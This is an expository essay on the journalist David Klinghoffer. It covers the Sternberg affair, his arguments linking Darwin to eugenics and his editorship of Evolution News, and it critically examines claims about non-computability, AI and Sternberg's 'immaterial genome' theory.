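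Klinghoffer's account of the hostility has therefore held up fairly well, but his account of the journal's side is weaker. He called the society's statement "vaguely ecclesiastical" and said the society had denied the article's orthodoxy without addressing its arguments. He left out the society's complaints that Sternberg had bypassed the associate editors and that a journal of classification was the wrong place for the article. Omitting these complaints let him accuse the critics of circular reasoning. He said they had long dismissed intelligent design because no peer-reviewed journal had published it, and now objected to its publication because it was unscientific. The charge has some force against critics who had used the argument about peer review. But passing review at one journal shows only that a few reviewers thought an article worth printing.

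He also wrote that Sternberg had "his career all but ruined". Eugenie Scott, the director of NCSE, disagreed in Michigan Public's *Intelligent Design and Academic Freedom* (2005), a report by National Public Radio. She said that Sternberg had kept his job, pay, office and research privileges, and summed up his complaint as "People weren't nice to him." That summary is too dismissive, since a department head wanted him gone, but she was right that he had kept his job. His clearest professional loss came at the end of 2006, when the museum declined to renew his title and offered him the lesser one of research collaborator.

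Klinghoffer closed the article by calling the case an instance of "one religion persecuting a rival". The persecutor, in his view, was secularism, with Darwinism as an essential ingredient. The Reason column *God vs. Darwin* called this idea nonsense, because many Christians and Jews accept evolution and there were militant atheists long before Darwin. The charge also fits Sternberg awkwardly, since Klinghoffer himself reported that Sternberg did not advocate intelligent design, and Sternberg told National Public Radio that he thought it fatally flawed.

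### Two essays against Darwinism

That August, Klinghoffer set out a more general reason to distrust biologists in National Review's *Designs On Us* (2005). The New Republic had surveyed conservative journalists and found that nearly all of them, including several of his old colleagues, doubted intelligent design and not Darwin. Klinghoffer declined to discuss the biology. He asked how a layman should choose between a scientific majority and a dissenting minority, and answered with an argument borrowed from his opponents:

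1. According to evolutionary psychology, which explains human behaviour by its past effects on reproduction, men fight to defend their status because status won their ancestors mates.
2. Since Darwin, universities have replaced religious institutions as the source of intellectual prestige, and intelligent design threatens that prestige.
3. Darwinists should therefore expect secular academics to defend Darwinism fiercely, whether or not it is true.

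He found signs of this in the language of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which called intelligent design "non-scientific". The psychologist Steven Pinker had listed such phrases among the verbal weapons academics use to protect established ideas.

But the argument applies to everyone. A scientist who overthrew Darwin would become one of the most famous people in history, so the advocates of design have a motive too. A disinterested critic would also call an idea unscientific if it were. Klinghoffer exempts religious people because he thinks only the belief that humans are made in God's image lets anyone pursue truth dispassionately. But religious scholars also compete for standing, and nothing in that belief stops them. He concludes only that laymen have a reason to doubt the majority, "not necessarily to reject it". Even so, knowing that both sides have motives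 doesn't help a layman decide which to believe.

Klinghoffer also pointed out that design theorists had published in peer-reviewed journals. Rob Crowther, the Discovery Institute's communications director, recalled in ID the Future's *Evolution News Evolves* (2025) that the only such paper in 2004 was Meyer's.

The other essay, *Happy Darwin Day!* (2007), concerns Darwin's moral legacy. Klinghoffer published it on Darwin's birthday in the Daily Standard, the website of a conservative weekly, and the Washington Examiner now hosts it. He noted that 2007 was the centenary of the first compulsory sterilisation law, which Indiana passed for people it considered "idiots" and "imbeciles". Some 30 states followed by the early 1930s, and by 1958 American authorities had sterilised about 60,000 people against their will. He wrote that German doctors followed California's example.

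To connect this history to Darwin, Klinghoffer quoted a passage from *The Descent of Man* in which Darwin observes that civilised societies keep their weak members alive, and that any breeder of animals would think this harmful to the race. He also quoted the Harvard geneticist Edward East, who in 1927 called the tenets of eugenics "strict corollaries" of evolution, an inference Klinghoffer thought reasonable. He acknowledged that Darwin himself opposed discriminating against the weak, though he did not quote Darwin's further statement that neglecting them would damage "the noblest part of our nature". He then linked the same outlook to the philosopher Peter Singer's defence of infanticide for some disabled newborns and to prenatal screening for Down syndrome.

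Historians accept part of this. Darwin inspired his cousin Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, and many leading eugenicists were evolutionary biologists. Even *Dr. West, meet Dr. Tinkle, Creationist eugenicist*, a critical reply to Klinghoffer and his colleagues published on The Panda's Thumb in 2007, grants that the movement drew much of its scientific prestige from Darwin. But it lists several other sources, among them Mendelian genetics, the rising authority of medicine, class prejudice and hostility to immigrants. It cites the historian John Waller, who found explicit calls for eugenic measures in Britain before *On the Origin of Species*.

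The critic's best example is William Tinkle, a geneticist who rejected evolution and helped found the Creation Research Society. In a 1939 textbook, Tinkle recommended that institutions keep "defective people" from having children. His 1967 book still favoured sterilisation, and also blamed the teaching of evolution for weakening respect for life. Other believers held similar views. Crosscut's *Bruce Chapman is right* (2007) quotes a minister who preached that "the Christian must be guided by the eugenic ideal", and recommends Christine Rosen's history of the many American clergy who agreed.

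The logic also has a gap, because natural selection describes which organisms leave more offspring, not which ones should. People with large families are fit in Darwin's sense, so a eugenicist who called them unfit was using some other standard, usually intelligence or respectability. Farmers had bred animals selectively for thousands of years before Darwin, and the passage Klinghoffer quotes appeals to their experience. Darwinism made eugenics look scientific, which mattered a great deal in the 1920s, but a person could accept either one without the other.

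The same critic noted that the Talmud advises marrying into families of scholars and avoiding families with leprosy or epilepsy. This is awkward for Klinghoffer, who treats the Talmud as an authority. He could fairly reply that advice to suitors is very different from surgery imposed by the state, and that Jewish law forbids castration.

John Derbyshire, the National Review colleague whom Klinghoffer had named as an opponent in 2005, responded to another of his articles, on Darwin's supposed influence on Hitler. In a reply quoted by Patashnik in *Words You Don't Hear Every Day*, Derbyshire asked whether Klinghoffer thought a true theory could never have evil consequences, and pointed out that Iran was using Einstein's physics to build nuclear weapons. Klinghoffer had expressly set the science aside in the Darwin Day essay, so the objection doesn't refute him there. It does limit the essay's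 force, since readers could accept all of its history and still think Darwin was right.

### From fellow to editor

Klinghoffer's bylines suggest that he probably became a fellow at the Discovery Institute in 2005, and he was certainly one by early 2007. In August 2005 National Review described him only as a Forward columnist and author, but the Claremont Review of Books called him a senior fellow at about that time, and the Daily Standard did so in February 2007.

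The Penguin Random House biography that places him in the Religion, Liberty & Public Life programme probably dates from before August 2007, because it lists no book later than the one on Jesus. A later biography on ElevenReader, an audiobook service, mentions *The Gift of Rest* (2011) and calls him a senior fellow of the Center for Science and Culture. He therefore changed programmes in 2005 or later, probably by 2010, when he edited a book defending Meyer.

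The date he became editor is less clear. ReligionLink, a directory of sources for journalists, lists him as editor of Evolution News & Views. The site had dropped that name by March 2018, so he was editor before then, perhaps long before. His Salvo page lists him as editor under the site's next name, Evolution News & Science Today.

### The site and its books

Evolution News began in December 2004, a month before the Sternberg article. Crowther proposed it after reading about blogs, which were then new to most organisations. Reporters were asking the institute many questions, and he wanted the institute to explain intelligent design itself rather than have CNN or the New York Times do it. Early posts each examined a press report, often objecting that the journalist had confused intelligent design with creationism, though Crowther says they also praised reporters who got it right. John West,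 a political scientist at the institute, wrote some of the first corrections, aimed at the Washington Post and the Boston Globe.

By September 2025 the site had published more than 14,000 articles by nearly 200 contributors, or just under two a day for two decades. Andrew McDiarmid, who hosts the institute's podcast, credited this output to the "careful editorial oversight" of Klinghoffer as editor and West as editor-in-chief. He did not explain how they divide the work. At most publications an editor-in-chief sets policy while the editor under him chooses and prepares the daily articles, and West's part in renaming the site fits that pattern. Klinghoffer also writes for the site, on subjects from scientific controversies to news about the site, such as the launch of a Spanish version in 2018.

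As he did at National Review, Klinghoffer edits specialists for general readers. But a literary editor can send a book to a reviewer who will hate it, while at Evolution News the conclusion is settled in advance and the editor chooses how to argue for it.

Klinghoffer edited *Signature of Controversy*, a free 105-page electronic book published in May 2010. It defends *Signature in the Cell* (2009), in which Meyer set out his argument from DNA at length. The contributors are all fellows of the institute, including Meyer and Sternberg, who was a fellow by then. They criticize the evolutionary biologist Francisco Ayala, among others, and Meyer accuses him of reviewing *Signature in the Cell* without having read it.

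*Debating Darwin's Doubt* (2015) does the same for Meyer's next book, on the Cambrian explosion. It is much longer and takes up more technical criticism. Charles Marshall, a palaeontologist at Berkeley, had argued in *Science* that new animal forms came largely from rewiring the networks that switch genes on and off, so evolution did not need many new genes. Meyer replied that rewiring a network also requires new information, and that the origin of the genes still has to be explained. This is a real scientific disagreement, and collecting the replies makes the institute's side easy to follow. Readers who want the critics' full case have to find the original reviews, because both volumes present it mainly through the replies.

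### A new name in 2025

In September 2025 the site became Science and Culture Today. Nathan Jacobson, who designed the new version, had pressed for the change because he thought "Evolution News" was too narrow for what the site now published. He wanted "science" in the title, and West suggested adding "culture", after the name of the Center. McDiarmid added that the old name drew attention to the case against evolution, while the institute also wants to make a positive case for design in fields from astronomy to zoology. Klinghoffer, still the editor, called the relaunch a "back to the future" move, a return to the Center's original aim of joining science and culture.

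The redesign follows the same thinking. It replaced a blog-style front page, which showed the latest seven posts, with one that looks like a news site and has dozens of articles, videos and podcasts. An index sorts the archive by scientific discipline and by cultural subjects such as faith and ethics. Readers can also listen to the articles.

In *Evolution News & Views is gone*, a discussion on the Peaceful Science forum, one critic predicted that neither the content nor the institute's "fear of user comments" would change. Another wondered whether the broader name would make room for more partisan politics. The complaint about comments is fair, because the site began as a check on other people's accuracy, yet a biologist who finds a mistake in one of its articles cannot point it out in a comment underneath. Crowther also expected the content to stay the same, with the renamed site playing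 "the very same role it's always played".

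## How did artificial intelligence and the mind enter his writing?

Klinghoffer has written little about artificial intelligence. The main piece under his name is a post of three short paragraphs from December 2017. On Mind Matters, the Discovery Institute's site about AI, the only item tagged with his name is about science journalism. He may have written others among the thousands of posts at Evolution News, but AI was evidently a side interest. He has said much more about mind in nature. In *Plato's Revenge* (2025) he presents the theory that an immaterial source of information shapes every living cell, and he has said that the source is intelligent. Both the 2017 post and the book depend on claims about what computers cannot do.

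### The 2017 post

In *Intelligent Design and Artificial Intelligence*, Klinghoffer recommended an ID the Future interview with Robert Marks, an electrical and computer engineer at Baylor University. He gave Marks's argument in three steps:

1. Evolution isn't computable, meaning that nobody can successfully model it.
2. The qualities that make human intelligence special aren't computable either.
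3. AI robots will therefore not take over the world, become conscious or displace the human race.

Klinghoffer wrote without hedging that Marks and his colleagues "have shown" the first step, and that the fears in the third step are fantasies "incompatible with reality".

In computer science, a problem is non-computable if no step-by-step procedure can solve it in every case, however long the computer runs. Alan Turing gave the standard example in 1936. Suppose a program could determine whether any given program would eventually stop. Someone could then write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior and does the opposite, stopping if the prediction is "runs forever" and running forever if the prediction is "stops". The prediction is wrong either way, so the first program can't exist.

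Marks's claim about evolution is much weaker than Turing's. Klinghoffer quotes him as saying, "There exists no model successfully describing undirected Darwinian evolution." Turing's proof covers every program anyone could write, but the lack of a good model so far doesn't show that one is impossible.

Marks and two co-authors criticise biologists' computer simulations of evolution in *Introduction to Evolutionary Informatics* (2017). They start from a theorem that no search method beats blind guessing when averaged over all possible problems, so a program that does better must have had help suited to its problem. They measure this help in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the improvement in the odds. If guessing succeeds one time in a million and the program one time in ten, the help comes to about 17 bits, which they credit to the programmer. This is fair criticism of simulations that contain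 the answer in advance. But organisms don't face a random sample of all possible problems. Small genetic changes often have small effects, so a near relative of a working organism has a decent chance of working too, and this can provide the help without a programmer.

The step about human intelligence needs evidence that people do something no procedure can do. Turing's proof doesn't provide it, because people can't always tell whether a program will stop either. The physicist Roger Penrose has made the best-known attempt to provide it. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose argues that mathematicians can see that the statement is true, so their minds don't follow such rules. But they can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, and nobody has a guarantee that human reasoning is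 consistent.

Marks also uses the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment in ID the Future's *The Dangers, Limits and Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The episode repeats an interview that may be the one Klinghoffer recommended. In the thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rule book. His answers are perfect, yet he understands nothing, so Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Critics reply that the man and the rule book together might understand. Even if Searle is right, his argument puts no limit on what a machine can do, because it assumes that the room answers perfectly.

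### Harm without consciousness

Klinghoffer rejects machine consciousness, takeover and displacement on the ground of non-computability, but each needs a separate argument. Non-computability applies most directly to consciousness. If experience depends on something no procedure can produce, a computer that only follows procedures doesn't have experience.

Whether machines could take over or displace people depends on what the machines can do. The smallpox virus has no mind, and it killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. Automatic exchanges replaced telephone operators even though they couldn't understand conversations. To rule out a takeover, Marks would have to show that planning, persuasion and other routes to power require non-computable abilities, not just that people have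 such abilities.

A few weeks after Klinghoffer's post, in ID the Future's *Don't Raise the White Flag to Our AI Overlords Just Yet* (2018), Marks answered fears of an AI takeover by pointing to a qualitative gulf between humans and computers, though such a gulf doesn't show which is more powerful.

Klinghoffer wrote about the displacement of the human race, not of workers, so the example of the telephone operators doesn't directly refute him. Marks treats employment as a separate matter. In ID the Future's *Computer Engineer Bob Marks Discusses the Perils and Promise of AI*, he denies that quantum computing will lead to consciousness and then discusses how automation will change the workplace.

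### The Walter Bradley Center

Seven months after the post, the Discovery Institute set up the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence to pursue these questions. It opened in Seattle on 11 July 2018, according to Dembski's *Launch of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence*. Marks directs the center, which is named after an engineer who co-wrote *The Mystery of Life's Origin* (1984), an early influence on intelligent design. In the announcement, Mind Matters' *The Threat, Promise, and Limits of AI* (2018), the institute asked whether people are unique creatures or "meat-clad robots".

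The Center's mission is to study AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", the view that humans differ in kind, not only in degree, from animals and machines. Like Evolution News, it starts from its main conclusion, but its agenda is wider than that of Klinghoffer's post. The announcement listed job losses, privacy, addictive products and Stephen Hawking's fear of catastrophe as matters to investigate. William Dembski, a mathematician and design theorist, was closer to Klinghoffer in his speech for the launch, excerpted in ID the Future's *Bill Dembski on the AI Boogeyman, and the Real AI Danger* (2018). He saw no evidence that AI could take over or become conscious.

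The Walter Bradley Center's *About the Center* says, "Computers are incapable of nonalgorithmic operations." That is true almost by definition, since an algorithm is the kind of procedure a computer follows. The dispute is over whether people perform any nonalgorithmic operations.

In the Peaceful Science forum discussion *The Discovery Institute's Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, a scientist who applies machine learning to biology and medicine described a "split reaction" to the center's launch. The scientist was glad to see the institute move beyond "the anti-evolution drum" and thought a debate about values might require less technical knowledge than one about origins. But the move also brought the institute into the scientist's own field.

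### Creativity and the Riemann hypothesis

Creativity is easier to test than consciousness because it leaves results that others can examine. Marks argues in *Non-Computable You* (2022) that computers will never be creative. He favours a standard named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace, under which a program counts as creative only if its designers can't explain how it produced its output.

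On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

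A defender of Marks can reply that a human guided the work. Alpöge said he steered the approach, and Claude had learned from mathematics that people wrote. But in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Doctoral students also learn from other people's work and follow a supervisor's suggestions, and mathematicians still credit them with ideas.

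Marks has a better defence in the theory of computation. A program that listed every possible proof in order of length would eventually reach a proof of any provable theorem, so finding one never required a non-computable ability. The Riemann proof therefore doesn't refute the claim that minds have such abilities. But if a computer can settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics without being creative, then creativity in Marks's sense isn't necessary for work that people had always regarded as highly creative. The defence also gives little reassurance about displacement.

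### The immaterial genome

Klinghoffer's interest in Richard Sternberg's biology began separately. He had known Sternberg since reporting on Sternberg's dispute with the Smithsonian, and in 2012 he heard him present the idea of the immaterial genome to a small group in Seattle. Ann Gauger, a biologist in the room, said that if the idea was true, it changed everything. In an ID the Future interview about the book *Plato's Revenge* (2025), Klinghoffer says the talk gave him a chill. He also says that a dream in Rome in 2007 prompted Sternberg to work on the idea in earnest. In the dream, an Orthodox priest opened an ancient book filled with figures of organisms.

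Sternberg hypothesizes that the information shaping an organism lies partly outside its DNA and outside physical space and time. In ID the Future's *Richard Sternberg on the Information Beyond the Genome* (2025), a repeat of an older interview, he argues that about 20,000 protein-coding genes are not enough to explain a human being. Klinghoffer reports that Sternberg finds the same shortage after adding the cell's other physical sources of information, and even in yeast.

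The number of genes is a poor measure of what they can build. DNA works more like a recipe than a blueprint, since cells apply the same instructions repeatedly and respond to their neighbours. Similarly, a few lines of code can draw a fractal, a pattern with endless fine detail, without containing a picture of it.

Sternberg also draws on Georg Cantor's proof that a set always has more subsets than members. Ten objects, for example, have 1,024 subsets. Sternberg infers that a sperm or egg cell can't contain all the information for the organism. The theorem doesn't establish that any information is missing, because an organism doesn't need a separate record of every combination of its parts.

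Sternberg's more interesting argument draws on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who observed that cells make and repair the parts that do the making and repairing, while ordinary machines depend on outside builders. Sternberg thinks these loops may have non-computable aspects, and that understanding them would show how far artificial life is possible. Klinghoffer gives the subject a chapter, whose title in the 2026 Polish edition, *Zemsta Platona*, translates as "More than Machines".

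The title refers to Plato, whose *Timaeus* describes a divine craftsman who shapes the world by copying eternal, immaterial forms. Klinghoffer hadn't read it closely before he encountered Sternberg's theory. When he did, he found parts of it "straight out of an ID playbook". For instance, Plato argues that only one world exists, which Klinghoffer takes as a rejection of the multiverse. The parallel is loose, because modern multiverse theories come from physics and Plato was reasoning about the perfection of the craftsman's model. Plato's speaker also calls his account only a "likely" one.

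### Working out Bremermann's limit

Klinghoffer insists that the theory rests on "hard numbers", not just philosophy. The main number in the passage he reads on ID the Future is a limit from Hans-Joachim Bremermann, a German-born mathematician who asked how much information a computer the size of the Earth could have processed during the Earth's lifetime.

Bremermann combined two equations from physics. Einstein's E = mc² gives the energy in a mass, and quantum theory ties energy to a maximum rate of change through Planck's constant, h. Dividing c² by h gives about 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram. The rest is multiplication:

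- The Earth's mass is about 6 × 10^24 kilograms, so the whole planet could process about 8 × 10^74 bits per second.
- The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, or 1.4 × 10^17 seconds.
- The total is about 10^92 bits.

Klinghoffer gives 10^93. The difference hardly matters, since he says the cell far exceeds the limit. A later bound from the physicist Seth Lloyd allows about four times as many operations, which doesn't matter much either.

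A problem that needs more processing than this is called transcomputational. A procedure for solving it may exist but would take too long, whereas a non-computable problem has no such procedure. Evidence that cells face transcomputational problems would therefore not support the 2017 claim about human minds.

### Possibilities and operations

Sternberg's example is the spliceosome, a molecular machine that cuts pieces out of a gene's RNA copy and joins up the rest. It can often do this in several ways. One fruit-fly gene, *Dscam*, has 38,016 possible versions. Even 310 genes with only two versions each would give more than 10^93 combinations.

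A huge number of possible outcomes doesn't mean that anything has to process a huge amount of information. For example, 310 coins can land in 2^310 arrangements of heads and tails, or about 2 × 10^93. When someone throws them on the floor, they land in one arrangement, and nothing has to compute the others. Recording the result takes only 310 bits.

It therefore matters whether Sternberg is counting possibilities or operations. In the older interview, he speaks of the "number of combinations" becoming astronomical. Klinghoffer, however, told the conservative journalist John Zmirak that "the operations of a cell are transcomputational" in the interview *'Without Excuse'* (Zmirak, 2025). These can't be physical operations in the cell. A typical human cell has around 10^14 atoms, and if every one changed state 10^13 times a second for a century, the total would be only about 3 × 10^36 state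 changes.

Sternberg could answer that this is his point, since the cell needs more processing than it can do itself. Coins can land in any arrangement, but a cell has to reach one of the few that keep it alive. This is a reasonable reply, but protein folding is a counterexample. A chain of 100 amino acids has about 198 flexible joints. If each joint has three positions, the chain has about 3 × 10^94 possible shapes, again more than 10^93. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that a slightly longer protein, ribonuclease, can regain its working shape in a test tube. Attractions between its parts pull it towards a stable shape, so it doesn't have to try every one.

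A defender could then ask where the right sequence of amino acids came from. That question is about the history of life, and the answer might be natural selection or a designer in the past. The question gives no reason to think that an immaterial source is guiding the protein now.

Sternberg may have a calculation that avoids these objections. Klinghoffer calls his own book a preview of a two-volume technical work that Sternberg was still writing in 2025. To make the case, Sternberg would need to identify a specific task, show that the cell completes it, and show that no shortcut exists.

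### From missing information to an intelligent agent

Klinghoffer claims more than the numbers would support even if they were right. He agrees with a comparison between DNA and a musical organ that someone has to play. In the ID the Future interview, he says the player is "an intelligent agent" and is "necessarily, not in our space time". The comparison comes from the physiologist Denis Noble, who attributes much of the control to the cell and the body, which are both physical.

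The argument has two gaps. If the known physical sources fall short, the reason could be that biologists haven't found or understood all of them. An immaterial source also needn't be intelligent. Mathematical truths, if they exist outside space and time, don't plan anything. In the *Timaeus*, the craftsman does the designing and uses the forms only as models.

Sternberg is more careful in the older interview, where he says the argument doesn't show where the extra information comes from. He does believe in a cosmic mind. *Intelligent Design advocates buy into Platonic nonsense* (The Panda's Thumb, 2025) quotes his website, where he writes that the universe emanates from *Nous*, the Greek word for mind. But he presents this as his philosophical position, following the ancient Platonist Proclus.

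Zmirak asked Klinghoffer why this wasn't a "god of the gaps" argument, one that treats missing knowledge as evidence of God. Klinghoffer joked about a "Plato-of-the-gaps move" and said that Sternberg calls the patterns only "tantamount" to Plato's forms. His reply clarifies how closely Sternberg follows Plato but doesn't explain why a gap in present knowledge should count as evidence of anything immaterial.

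The Panda's Thumb offers natural selection as the alternative. Worms with different genes respond differently to damage around the mouth, and those that happen to regrow a working mouth leave more offspring. Over time, worms get better at repair without an ideal form to guide them. This explanation works well for injuries that recur over many generations. New injuries are harder to explain, though a general repair mechanism can handle them, as a thermostat can correct a temperature it has never recorded.

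### Levin's Platonic space and machines

Klinghoffer found support in the work of Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University who studies how groups of cells build and repair bodies. As Klinghoffer was finishing the book, he was "very startled" to find a preprint in which Levin proposed that Platonic forms influence living things. Levin doesn't advocate intelligent design, which made the agreement more valuable. The preprint also made Klinghoffer want to "stake a claim for Sternberg" before others claimed the idea.

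The two theories resemble each other. In passages that The Panda's Thumb quotes, Levin proposes a non-physical space that contains mathematical facts and "kinds of minds", and says that patterns from this space influence how bodies grow. But he doesn't infer a designer. He describes bodies as "pointers" into the space, meaning physical interfaces through which its patterns can act.

Levin also tentatively extends his proposal to machines, listing evolution, bioengineering "and possibly AI" as the things that produce these pointers. If he is right, engineers might build a machine through which a mind could act, even if they didn't know how to design a mind. That conflicts with the 2017 post, in which Klinghoffer dismissed machine consciousness as fantasy. He didn't mention this part of the proposal to ID the Future or Zmirak.

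Sternberg's theory doesn't help Klinghoffer much here. In the post, non-computable qualities set human intelligence apart, but in Sternberg's theory yeast has an immaterial genome just as people do. The theory therefore puts the important boundary between organisms and machines rather than between humans and everything else. Klinghoffer would still need to explain why an immaterial source can work through a yeast cell but not through a computer. Rosen's point that cells build themselves is the best candidate in the book's material, though it would not exclude a future machine that built itself.
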